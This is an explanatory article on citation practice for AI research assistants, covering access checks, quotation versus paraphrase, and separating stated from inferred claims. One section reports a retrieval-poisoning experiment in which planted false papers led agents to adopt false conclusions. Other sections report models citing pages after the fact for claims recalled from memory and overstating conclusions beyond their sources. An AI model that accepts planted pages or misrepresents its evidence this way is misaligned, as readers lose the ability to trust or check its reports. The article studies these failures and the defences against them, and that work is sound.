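The assistant should say whether access is paid or restricted, and whether it read the full text or only the abstract. Otherwise the reader may open the link and find only a login page. The assistant's own access may differ from the reader's, so it may need an extra test to find out what the reader will see. In the link-checker experiment, 10% to 20% of addresses gave no clear result, partly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a blocked page is invented, or cite it as if it had read it. If a free preprint exists, the assistant can link to that and say which version it used.

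For the Northgate quotation, the result might look like this:

> Northgate Software, *Our Four-Day Week*, company report on its own trial, March 2025, page 12, under "Output". Free PDF; copy saved 3 June 2026.

That is too much to print after every sentence, so the text can show the name, the kind of source and the page, and a preview can hold the rest. Seven of the nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined already showed previews when the user hovered over a reference.

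### Several pages with one origin

KPMG also stated in its report that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, citing "KPMG research". GPTZero reports that news outlets repeated the figure, and that KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month gives 71% for what seems to be the same question. An assistant that cited three of those news stories would give its reader only one piece of evidence, because all three repeat KPMG's figure.

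Pages that copy a survey add no evidence to it. If the survey has a 10% chance of being wrong, three pages that copy it are still wrong 10% of the time. If three separate surveys each had a 10% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. The true gain is smaller because real surveys share methods and blind spots. Copies often share an unusual number, the same phrasing or a press release. Two papers can also look independent although they analyse the same data. The assistant should trace such pages to their origin, cite that, and mention the others only as repetitions.

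Repetition can mislead the assistant as well as the reader. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly.

### When the page itself is false

A citation can pass all seven steps and still lead to a false page, perhaps one that somebody wrote so that AI systems would cite it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents handle such pages. For each of 100 research tasks, a model devised a false conclusion, which the team checked by hand against authoritative sources. The model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion in the style of research papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, under the names of institutions with high, medium or low authority. The team kept a document only if five different models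 with web search all identified it as misleading. They added the remaining 5,933 documents to the material the agents searched, without publishing them on the web.

Two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with three different models. Without planted documents, none of their reports adopted the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports presented the false conclusion as their own finding. This rate changed little with more planted documents (61.0% with three, 58.3% with five) or with their rank in the search results. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the agents received the documents at the start and 85.5% when they received them just before writing, possibly because early documents leave time for other evidence to displace them.

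The agents also adopted the false conclusion more often when the documents looked like research papers (61.0% of cases) than when they looked like social media posts (37.5%), and high-authority institutions were more persuasive than low-authority ones. Anyone can imitate the look of a paper, so the assistant should confirm that the institution or journal named on the page published it.

All three models that powered the agents were among the five that had identified every document as misleading when asked directly, but they often failed to do so during a long task. This suggests that an assistant needs an explicit checking step when it accepts evidence.

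The 54.7% comes from an experiment that placed a false document within the agents' reach, and it covers only the most persuasive kind, a paper from a high-authority institution. It therefore doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong on the open web. The models tested were also weaker than the best ones now available. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three, but it received them through its interface for local files, which may have made it more likely to accept them.

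Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had adoption rates of 60–76% without them. An instruction to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources reduced the rates to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced them to 20–58%. With both defences, the rate fell to 15% for one model but was still 62% for another. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. For a claim that decides the answer, an assistant should look for a second source with its own evidence, and tell the reader if it doesn't find one. Developers can't rely on existing benchmarks to catch these failures because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), none checks the whole chain from the claim to the reliability of its source.

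### How many citations to give

Giving more citations doesn't make each one more reliable. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and 8.5% failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 and 4.2% failed. Gemini's deep research agent gave 113 per question, which would take a reader nearly four hours to check at two minutes each. *Cited but Not Verified* found that when models searched more deeply, their sentences matched the cited pages less well, although the links still worked.

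Too few citations leave some claims without a source. In Ouyang and Narechania's sample from 2025, DeepSeek averaged 2.1 references per answer, too few for an answer with a dozen separate claims. Claude gave exactly ten every time, probably because of a fixed setting. A fixed number makes little sense because one question may need a single figure and another may need a comparison of eight studies.

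For most claims, one citation to the best source is enough. A second is worth adding if it provides independent evidence, disagrees with the first, or is free to read when the first is not. The assistant can list other relevant pages separately as further reading, so that readers don't mistake them for evidence.

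## Choosing between quotation, paraphrase and summary

After the assistant finds a source the reader can open, it has to decide how closely to follow the source's wording. Readers can quickly check a sentence that stays close to the original, but an answer made only of excerpts may not answer the question.

### Five ways to use a source

Worledge and colleagues define five ways of using a source, which differ in how a sentence *s* relates to the passages *P* it cites. In the table, *P* ⇒ *s* means that *s* follows from *P*, so *s* adds nothing to the passages. *P* ⇔ *s* means that each follows from the other, so they contain the same information. The examples assume that page 12 of the invented Northgate report reads: "All 80 employees moved to a four-day week on full pay. Output per employee rose by 6% over six months."

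| Form | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | *s* = *P* | "All 80 employees moved to a four-day week on full pay. Output per employee rose by 6% over six months." |
| Quotation | *P* ⇔ *s*, with *P* in quotation marks inside *s* | At Northgate, "all 80 employees moved to a four-day week on full pay" and "output per employee rose by 6% over six months". |
| Paraphrase | *P* ⇔ *s* | Northgate gave its whole staff of 80 a four-day week without cutting their pay, and over half a year they produced 6% more per head. |
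| Entailed summary | *P* ⇒ *s* | Output per employee rose at Northgate during its four-day week. |
| Free text with additions | *P* ⇒ the cited part of *s* only | Output per employee rose at Northgate during its four-day week because staff were better rested. |

The Northgate report contains nothing about rest, but a citation at the end of the free-text sentence would seem to cover the part about rest too. Even a quotation or paraphrase matches only the passages it cites, so it can leave out something important from the next paragraph.

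To check a quotation, a reader has to find the words in the source and make sure the context doesn't change their meaning. For a paraphrase, the reader also has to compare its wording with the original. A summary requires deciding whether the missing details matter, and free text requires working out which parts have no source.

### How long each form takes to check

Worledge and colleagues measured these drawbacks with 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and consumers' medical questions. They compared seven systems. Five systems each produced one of the five forms from the same source passages, and four of these systems used OpenAI's GPT-4. The sixth generated answers with GPT-4 without source passages, then used a Google tool to find citations.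 The seventh was the version of Google's Gemini available in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one crowd workers, who had passed a screening test, rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility. For each sentence, they also judged whether the cited sources supported everything in it. A timer ran from when the sentence appeared beside its sources until the worker submitted this judgement. Since some people read faster than others, Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same worker's average for quoted sentences:

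*relative time to verify = time for this sentence ÷ this worker's average time for a quoted sentence*

A worker who averages 20 seconds on quotations and spends 30 on a paraphrase would get a value of 1.5. No worker checked citations for the same question in more than one form, so nobody could save time by remembering the sources.

Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, although they were supposed to contain the same information. Sentences from the system that answered from memory took about three times as long. Perceived utility rose as the wording became freer. Worledge and colleagues report a rise of up to 200%, but on a scale from 1 to 3 the average would have to go from the lowest possible score to the highest, so they may have rescaled the scores.

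Freer wording also came with weaker support. About 10% of quoted sentences lacked full support from their citations, compared with 11% of paraphrases, 15% of entailed summaries and 24% of the free text based on the same passages. The rate was 57% for the system that answered from memory and 83% for Gemini. The failures also became harder to see. In the quoted answers, 68% of the sentences without full support had no citation, which is obvious at a glance. In the entailed summaries, 67% of such sentences had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader can discover only by reading the source.

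The threefold difference isn't due to wording alone. The answers written from memory had an average of 3.1 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 in the quoted answers, so there was more to read. Only 14 of the workers took part in that comparison.

The advantage of quotation also depends on two features of the experiment. The instructions told workers they could trust every quotation to be word for word, so they didn't have to check the wording. The sources were already on the screen, with the cited passages highlighted. Suppose that under these conditions a quotation takes 20 seconds to check and a paraphrase takes 28, which is 40% longer. If the reader first needs a minute to open the page and find the passage, the totals are 80 and 88 seconds, and the paraphrase takes only 10% longer. Quotation therefore saves the largest share of checking time when the assistant guarantees the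 wording and shows the passage.

Measuring checking time per sentence also favours quotation because quoted answers are longer, averaging 57 words compared with 33 for entailed summaries. When Worledge and colleagues timed whole answers, summaries still took at least about as long to check as quotations, but the results were noisier. Paraphrased answers averaged 60 words and took longer to check than quoted ones. They were more useful to readers than quoted answers when the question asked for simpler language, but not for the medical and multi-source questions.

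GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are long out of date, so their rates of missing support are a poor guide to current assistants. The timing results are probably more relevant today, since they depend more on how people read than on which model wrote the sentence. Newer tests mostly measure support and exactness rather than time.

### Selecting quotations before writing

An assistant can write in its own words and still cite short passages if it chooses the passages first. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model first picks out short passages that bear on the question, and software discards any that it can't find word for word in the sources. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence. Finally, it writes each sentence in turn, using that sentence's group and the text so far. The group becomes the sentence's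 citation.

Choosing the source passages before writing a claim avoids a difficult search. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a claim that Z is X's maternal grandfather. One source names X's mother and another names her father, but neither supports the claim alone. A tool that looks for citations after the claim is written and tests one source at a time will reject both. An assistant that wrote the claim from the two passages already has the pair it needs to cite.

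Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method, which cites short passages, with one that cites whole documents, using an early Gemini model for both. With their method, the time people needed to check a text fell from 47 to 22 seconds for summaries of several documents and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers to questions. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 87.6% to 94.4% in the answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% in the summaries. A short passage supports less than the whole document around it, and the model often added a detail from nearby text it had not cited. Of 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or the one next to it. Citing whole sentences instead of fragments would fix some of these cases.

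Selecting quotations first and then writing from them takes several model calls, so it is slower and more expensive. *LLMQuoter* (2025) uses a small model, trained on a large model's choices, to select the quotations, which should reduce the cost. But if the quotations are badly chosen, the text written from them will be bad too. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, someone asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, and the quoted answer was that "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". The quotation came from a page about the actress Elaine Stritch, but the answer didn't name her.

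### Guaranteeing that a quotation is exact

Models that write out quotations themselves sometimes get them wrong. *VetScore* (2026), a test of cited answers to veterinary questions, found that 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% from Mistral Small 4. In *Verifiable by Construction*, which tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines, all the quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed a slightly more lenient check, but only 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Misquotation is therefore mainly a problem with small models, which developers may still use to save money.

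The simplest safeguard is string matching, in which software searches the source for the quoted words and rejects the quotation if they aren't there. The developer has to decide which differences to allow. Ignoring differences in spacing or in the style of quotation marks makes sense, but allowing ellipses is riskier because the words they replace may include a "not". To test a tool that sorts mismatches, *VetScore* used 100 excerpts that had failed to match. Of these, 37 differed from the source only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases and 19 contained invented text.

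Another approach is to have software copy quotations directly from the documents, so that the model doesn't write them. The developer Simon Willison describes an early version, Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar built-in feature. Software splits each document into sentences, the model indicates which ones support its claim, and software copies those sentences with their page numbers or character positions. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that the citations would point to real places in the documents. That guarantee doesn't cover the claim next to the copied passage, which the model still words freely. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, and Anthropic warns developers who use it to extract data that some values may lack a citation.

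Developers who run their own model can instead restrict which words it may write. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the model opens a quotation with a square bracket. It can then only continue a run of words that appears in the sources, or close the bracket. For instance, if the sources say only "output per employee rose", the model can't write "[output per employee increased". With this restriction, 98% to 100% of the quotations from three small models were exact, depending on the model and the dataset. Without it, the rate was as low as 37%. The remaining errors seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as a single unit, so the software didn't detect that a quotation had begun. The restriction also made answers slightly less fluent and roughly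 doubled the time they took to generate.

### What an exact quotation can still get wrong

A quotation can be exact and still misrepresent its context. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, one answer quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a page about Indian law. On that page, the sentence was a statement in an exam question that students had to judge true or false. Only three of the 1,383 citations in the quoted answers had this kind of problem, but string matching would catch none of them. In another example, from the workers' instructions, an answer about lithium batteries described how manufacturers isolate the metal and then quoted "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" meant products such as glass, ceramics and batteries. An assistant can catch some of these errors by rereading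 the sentences around each quotation and replacing words like "these" with what they refer to.

Selective quotation is harder to detect. If Northgate's next paragraph explained that the company had bought new software in the same month, the quotation about the 6% rise would still be exact, but it would mislead the reader. The assistant should therefore search the rest of the document for qualifications and alternative explanations before quoting a result. A longer excerpt helps only if the qualification is close by.

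The assistant can also quote the wrong passage. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers only with exact excerpts. They tested how well models choose the words to show, using 100 passages that researchers had marked by hand. The best model had an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of chosen words that were relevant with the share of relevant words that the model chose. The task is difficult partly because people may reasonably disagree about what to select. For a single query, the researchers kept 92 characters of one 4,700-character passage and about three-quarters of another.

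Quoting a source exactly does not make it reliable. An assistant could quote the planted documents from the experiment by Zhu and colleagues word for word, and the quotation marks might even make the false conclusion more convincing.

### Which form to use

Worledge and colleagues recommend choosing by how much harm an error could do and whether the reader can use the sources as they are. A lawyer searching case law needs extracts or quotations. Free text is fine for brainstorming, where errors do little harm. Patients who need a simpler version of their medical records are the hardest case, because an error could harm them but quotations wouldn't help them understand. For these patients, Worledge and colleagues suggest paraphrase or entailed summary, checked by an expert.

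For a research assistant, a somewhat more specific rule seems useful:

- Quote when the exact words matter, as in a definition, a contract, a dose or a disputed statement.
- Summarise when the answer combines several passages or the source is too long or technical for the reader, and attach the quotations that support the summary.
- Paraphrase only when the reader needs every detail but in different words.
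- Add material without a source only when an error would cost little, and mark it as the assistant's own.

The choice can differ from one sentence to the next. A report can quote the one figure that decides the question and summarise the background.

Whether a claim is worth checking depends on the stakes as well as on how long the check takes. Suppose that a claim takes 20 seconds to check as a quotation, 28 as a paraphrase and 60 as free text. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check always reveals the error, checking is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 200 seconds of the reader's time for a quotation, 280 for a paraphrase and 600 for free text. An error that would waste five minutes is therefore worth checking for in a quotation or a paraphrase but not in free text. Free text probably also contains more errors, which would make checking it more worthwhile.

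For most sentences in a report, a short summary with its supporting quotation one click away is a good compromise. The Northgate sentence could read "Output per employee rose at Northgate during its four-day week", and a preview could show the two sentences from page 12. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate display that splits a sentence into its separate claims and shows the excerpts for and against each. Most readers never open a preview, so a quotation that the answer depends on belongs in the text itself.

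The compromise works only if the quotation supports the whole sentence, and current models often fail at this. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%. Another language model judged the support, and its judgments closely matched those of two of the paper's authors on a sample of 70 claims. Most of the quotations that fell short supported part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week.

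Much of the missing evidence was in text the model had already read. When the judging model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. An assistant should therefore make a second pass to split each sentence into its claims, find a quotation for each, and delete any detail that no quotation supports. Most models also did better when told at the start that their quotations must support every point, but not enough to close the gap.

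The preview could also show whether a sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from its source. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on labelling their own sentences this way and found that they handled quotation well but struggled with inference. The labels would therefore be least reliable for inferences, which most need checking.

Quotations alone can supply the facts needed to answer a question without stating the answer. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, one question was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four exact quotations, which named the two directors and described one as Argentine and the other as British, but it never said that they come from different countries. Of 40 quoted answers to multi-source questions that workers had rated below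 the top score, 21 gave the facts without the conclusion.

The rule calls for a summary with its quotations attached. The entailed version began with "No" and gave both nationalities, but it cited only three of the four quotations. It left out the one that described Enrique Dawi, the director of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro*, as Argentine. One of the three it cited described the film as Argentine, but an Argentine film can have a foreign director. A second pass would have caught the omission. The answer makes four claims, two about who directed which film and two about the directors' nationalities, and each needs its own quotation. The assistant could then write "No. Enrique Dawi was Argentine and Reg Traviss is British" and cite two quotations for each director.

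Extra quotations wouldn't rescue the four-day-week answer's conclusion about office work, because neither trial report contains the assumption behind it.

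## Separating what was found from what was inferred

All five sentences of the four-day-week answer sound equally certain, but the assistant arrived at them in different ways. The reader has to know how it arrived at each one, because each way calls for a different kind of check.

### Five statuses

A claim can have one of five statuses, depending on how the assistant got it.

| Status | How the assistant got the claim | What it has to show |
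|---|---|---|
| Stated | A page it opened contains the claim | The passage |
| Calculated | It worked the claim out from figures in its sources | The figures, where each comes from, and the formula |
| Inferred | It drew the claim from its sources by some step other than arithmetic | The premises and the step |
| Recalled | The model produced the claim from its training | The fact that it opened no page |
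| Assumed | It took the claim for granted to reach another one | The assumption, beside the conclusion that depends on it |

The Northgate quotation is a stated claim, and the passage on page 12 is all the reader needs. The Calder figure is a calculated one:

*(1,260 − 1,200) ÷ 1,200 = 0.05, or 5%*

Showing the inputs also exposes a weakness in the original sentence, because the totals count calls for the whole centre while the Northgate figure is output per employee. If Calder had grown from 20 employees to 21 over the same period, output per employee would have stayed at 60 calls a week. The sentence should therefore read "the number of calls handled rose by 5%", and the assistant should add that it found no staffing figures.

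The assistant inferred the conclusion about office work by assuming, without saying so, that other offices resemble these two workplaces. If it searched for hospital trials and found none, it also inferred the sentence about hospitals, assuming that the search would have found any trial that existed. If it never searched, it only recalled that sentence, as it did the one about Ford, and the sentence deserves much less trust.

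An inference can be wrong even when every premise is accurate. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, had ten language models read the Instagram messages of 80 adolescents and predict their answers to questionnaires. The models often took supportive messages as evidence that a participant felt supported, even when the participant had reported otherwise. Quoting the messages exactly would not have revealed the mistake, because the models had equated receiving support with feeling it. A reader can question that inference only if the assistant states it.

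A single sentence can combine a claim found in a source with one that was recalled or calculated. In the note about PwC's AI investment, the $1 billion came from the press release, but the "0.5% of its annual fee income" was either recalled or calculated from a figure that the note didn't give. The assistant should split such a sentence or mark the part that the citation doesn't cover. But marking every sentence would make a report tiresome to read. Most claims in a good report are stated in a cited source, so the assistant can leave those unmarked and add a few words to the others, such as "calculated from the table on page 4" or "from memory, not looked up".

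Software should assign the status where possible, because models that label their own sentences do worst on inferences. Software can confirm that a quotation is in the source, redo a calculation, and check the log to see whether the assistant opened any page for a claim. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) tested a similar approach on synthetic data, where models had to tell whether independent publishers had confirmed a claim. Even large models that were given the rule for deciding this presented claims from a single publisher as established in 19–68% of the relevant cases. When a program applied the rule and passed the result to the model, nearly all of these errors disappeared. The program's task was easier than it would be in practice, because the test data defined independence exactly as the rule did, and real ownership records are less complete.

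Sometimes neither the software nor the model can identify where a claim came from. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a record format in which a missing measurement stays marked as missing, with a reason, instead of becoming a zero or a default score. Ozturk and Aydiner describe their own organisation's product and offer little evidence that it works, but the principle is sound. An assistant that can't establish a claim's status should record the status as unknown, not "stated".

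### Precedents from intelligence work and philanthropy

Like the reader of an AI report, a policymaker reading an intelligence briefing usually can't see the material behind it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), therefore requires analysts at US intelligence agencies to distinguish clearly between the underlying information and their own assumptions and judgments. The directive, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, defines a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

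The directive also requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and to explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they also name signs that would change their judgment. For the four-day week, the assistant would write that the conclusion covers only the two workplaces if other offices differ from them, and that a fall in output at an insurance office, for example, would count against the conclusion.

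ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Without a similar rule, an assistant could keep findings and inferences separate by reporting only what its sources state, which would leave the reader to work out the answer. Labelling inferences should make it easier to include them.

The directive has no separate category for calculations or for things an analyst remembers. *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covers more cases. It lists 18 kinds of support a writer may have for a claim, from careful study of the research to a vague impression, and separates studies the writer examined from studies the writer skimmed. Muehlhauser uses "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" to introduce a claim about sleep trackers that he took from review articles without looking at the original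 studies. For a fact whose source the writer has forgotten, he suggests "We do not recall our source for this information", followed by a remark that it should be easy to verify. An assistant could use the first wording almost unchanged when it has read only a search result, and the second for claims it recalls.

Muehlhauser's most thorough example is a charity review by the evaluator GiveWell with 125 endnotes, which he thinks is more than most analysts should attempt. He recommends concentrating on the claims that matter most to the conclusion. An assistant can keep the records with much less effort than a person can, but the reader's attention is just as limited, so the advice still applies to what it shows the reader.

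Neither document tests whether readers make better decisions when writers follow it. Both assume that writers know where their claims came from, which is often untrue of a language model.

### When a page supports a claim that came from memory

An assistant can open a page and correctly cite it for a claim that the model took from its training. This is a *post-rationalised citation*. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal influence on the statement. For example, a model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page with that sentence. The citation is faithful if the model used the page, but merely correct if the model took the answer from its training and then looked for a page that agreed, even though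 the output is identical in both cases.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether this happens in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had the model answer questions using five Wikipedia passages, then added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the runs in which the phrase appeared in the new answer, about two-thirds of them.

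In one version of the test, the model cited an altered passage 57% of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, and Ozturk and Aydiner repeat the figure in roughly that form, but the result doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

A reproduction from September 2026 gives lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. Their program took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for it. It then checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage. They also added a control that the original test lacked, which was to run the same passages without the planted words:

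*attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them*

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model was set to give the same output for the same input. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. All of these were cited somewhere in the answer before planting, so the fact that 79–90% were cited somewhere in it afterward does not show that planting caused the citations.

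The attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages were 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan can't say why the fourth rate was so much lower, and they advise against quoting the rate from any single dataset as a property of the model. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning did no better.

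In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan admit that in such cases the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words were in one of them. The test also can't show that the model had remembered the answer, because it could have read the Ledger article properly and then chosen its citation by matching words. Choosing a citation that way is still a fault, but a support check should catch many of these cases, since four words rarely state the whole claim.

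There is some evidence that models choose citations this way. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs to see which parts made it start a citation. Whether it cited depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the parts that mattered most. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering instead of following from it. They tested only one small model on very short questions.

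### Testing for memory by changing the facts

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly for reliance on memory. They looked for a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, and if it still gave the original value, it had relied on memory. They discarded answers that gave neither value, and answers that gave both without questioning the source.

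Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to 89–100% of these claims, even though the cited passages now gave a different date. They cited claims they had taken from the passages about as often.

The rates depend on how wrong the false date was. For the largest model, 8.5% of claims came from memory when the false date was 2–5 years off, and 17.6% when it was 120–200 years off. Models may therefore sometimes be reading the passage and rejecting an absurd date rather than ignoring the passage. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model did what a reader would want: it gave the date from the passage, added the date it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as relying on the passages.

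Remembered claims are harder to detect when the passages haven't been edited. In ordinary use, a support check can't detect a correct remembered claim, because the page does support it. Abbas and colleagues report that support checkers also did no better than chance in their experiment, which they attribute to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation doesn't quite fit the experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered dates. A competent checker should have detected the conflict, so the result probably reflects the small checking models they used.

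Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods. The best one measures how much the passages change the model's probability of writing the disputed word. It scored about 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because remembered claims are uncommon, most of the claims flagged at that level of accuracy would not be remembered ones. Suppose that 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and that a detector finds 70% of them but also flags 25% of the rest, which is about what a score of 0.79 allows. It would flag 57 remembered claims and 230 others, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't accurate enough to act on.

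These experiments all used small or old models, so they don't show how often a current research assistant cites a page for a claim that came from its training.

### Does it matter to a reader who only needs support?

*Corroborative* attribution points to a source that backs up a claim, and *contributive* attribution points to whatever led the model to make the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that applications often need both.

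A reader who just wants to know whether a claim is true has good reason to care only about corroboration. If a reliable page clearly gives the date of a treaty, the date is equally well supported whether the model got it from that page or from its training data. Similarly, it is accepted practice for a historian who already knows the date to find a reference to cite.

An assistant that searches for a source to support a claim it remembers may find one even when the claim is wrong. Suppose one page in five repeats a popular mistake, the model has learned that mistake, and the assistant looks through five independent pages for one that agrees. The probability that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The reader then sees a real page that supports the claim and nothing from the four in five that contradict it. If the assistant had based its answer on all five pages, it would usually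 have noticed the disagreement.

A model's memory also goes out of date. If a page now gives a new figure and the model repeats the old one, the citation leads to a page that contradicts the claim. Few readers open the page, so most won't notice. Correct citations for facts a model already knew are also poor evidence of how carefully it reads. Someone who spot-checks an assistant on topics the model knows well could trust it too much on unfamiliar ones.

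Readers can ignore where a claim came from when it states a settled fact and a clear passage supports it. The origin matters more when sources disagree, when the facts have changed recently, or when someone is deciding whether to rely on the assistant. If the log shows that the assistant wrote a claim before opening the supporting page, the assistant should look for pages that disagree and describe the claim as "recalled, then confirmed". The log can prove that the assistant opened no page, but not that it used a page it did open. To test that, developers can occasionally change a figure in a stored page and see whether the report changes to match. Ozturk and Aydiner did this five times with their own system, and the answer changed to match the new figure every time, though five trials can't rule out a fairly high failure rate.

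### Smoothing: when every citation passes and the conclusion overstates

A conclusion drawn from many sources can mislead even if each citation behind it is sound. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. The sentence about office work is a small example.

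In October 2026 they published SmoothScore, a method that measures smoothing in five steps:

1. A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps their hedges and scope.
2. Two agents go through every document that the report cites. One extracts passages that support the conclusion, and the other extracts passages that contradict, limit or qualify it.
3. A model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the conclusion and merges duplicates.
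4. It files each passage under its topic, so that evidence for and against the same point ends up side by side.
5. Another model, the judge, decides how much the conclusion would have to change to fit the evidence, and scores it from 1 to 5.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, 2 means it needs a caveat, and 3 means an important part of it, such as its scope or certainty, has to change. A score of 4 means it has to be narrowed substantially or present the evidence as mixed, and 5 means it has to be replaced. Singha Roy and colleagues count scores of 3 or more as material smoothing. The sentence about office work would presumably score at least 3, because its scope would have to shrink to two workplaces.

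The method was applied to seven systems, using 125 open-ended research questions from four datasets. Two of the systems, QUEST and DR Tulu, are open-source research agents. The last column of the table covers only the largest dataset, ResearcherBench.

| System | Main conclusions materially smoothed (range over four datasets) | Cited pages that the system opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 28% |
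| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 2% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | not observable |

The lowest share for any system on any dataset was 22.7%. Severe smoothing (a score of 4 or 5) was rare in the two GPT systems but affected 22% to 35% of Gemini's conclusions.

Some smoothed conclusions combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report described three techniques for making AI models more efficient and claimed that using all three "ensures" that very large models stay fast. The sources showed that each technique can help in some settings, but they included no test of all three together. Other conclusions dropped the conditions under which a result held, or turned "reduces the problem" into "fundamentally resolves" it. Smoothing was more pronounced when the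 question was which of two approaches was more promising, because the system was being asked to pick a winner. Someone who wants a balanced answer may do better to ask under what conditions each approach works.

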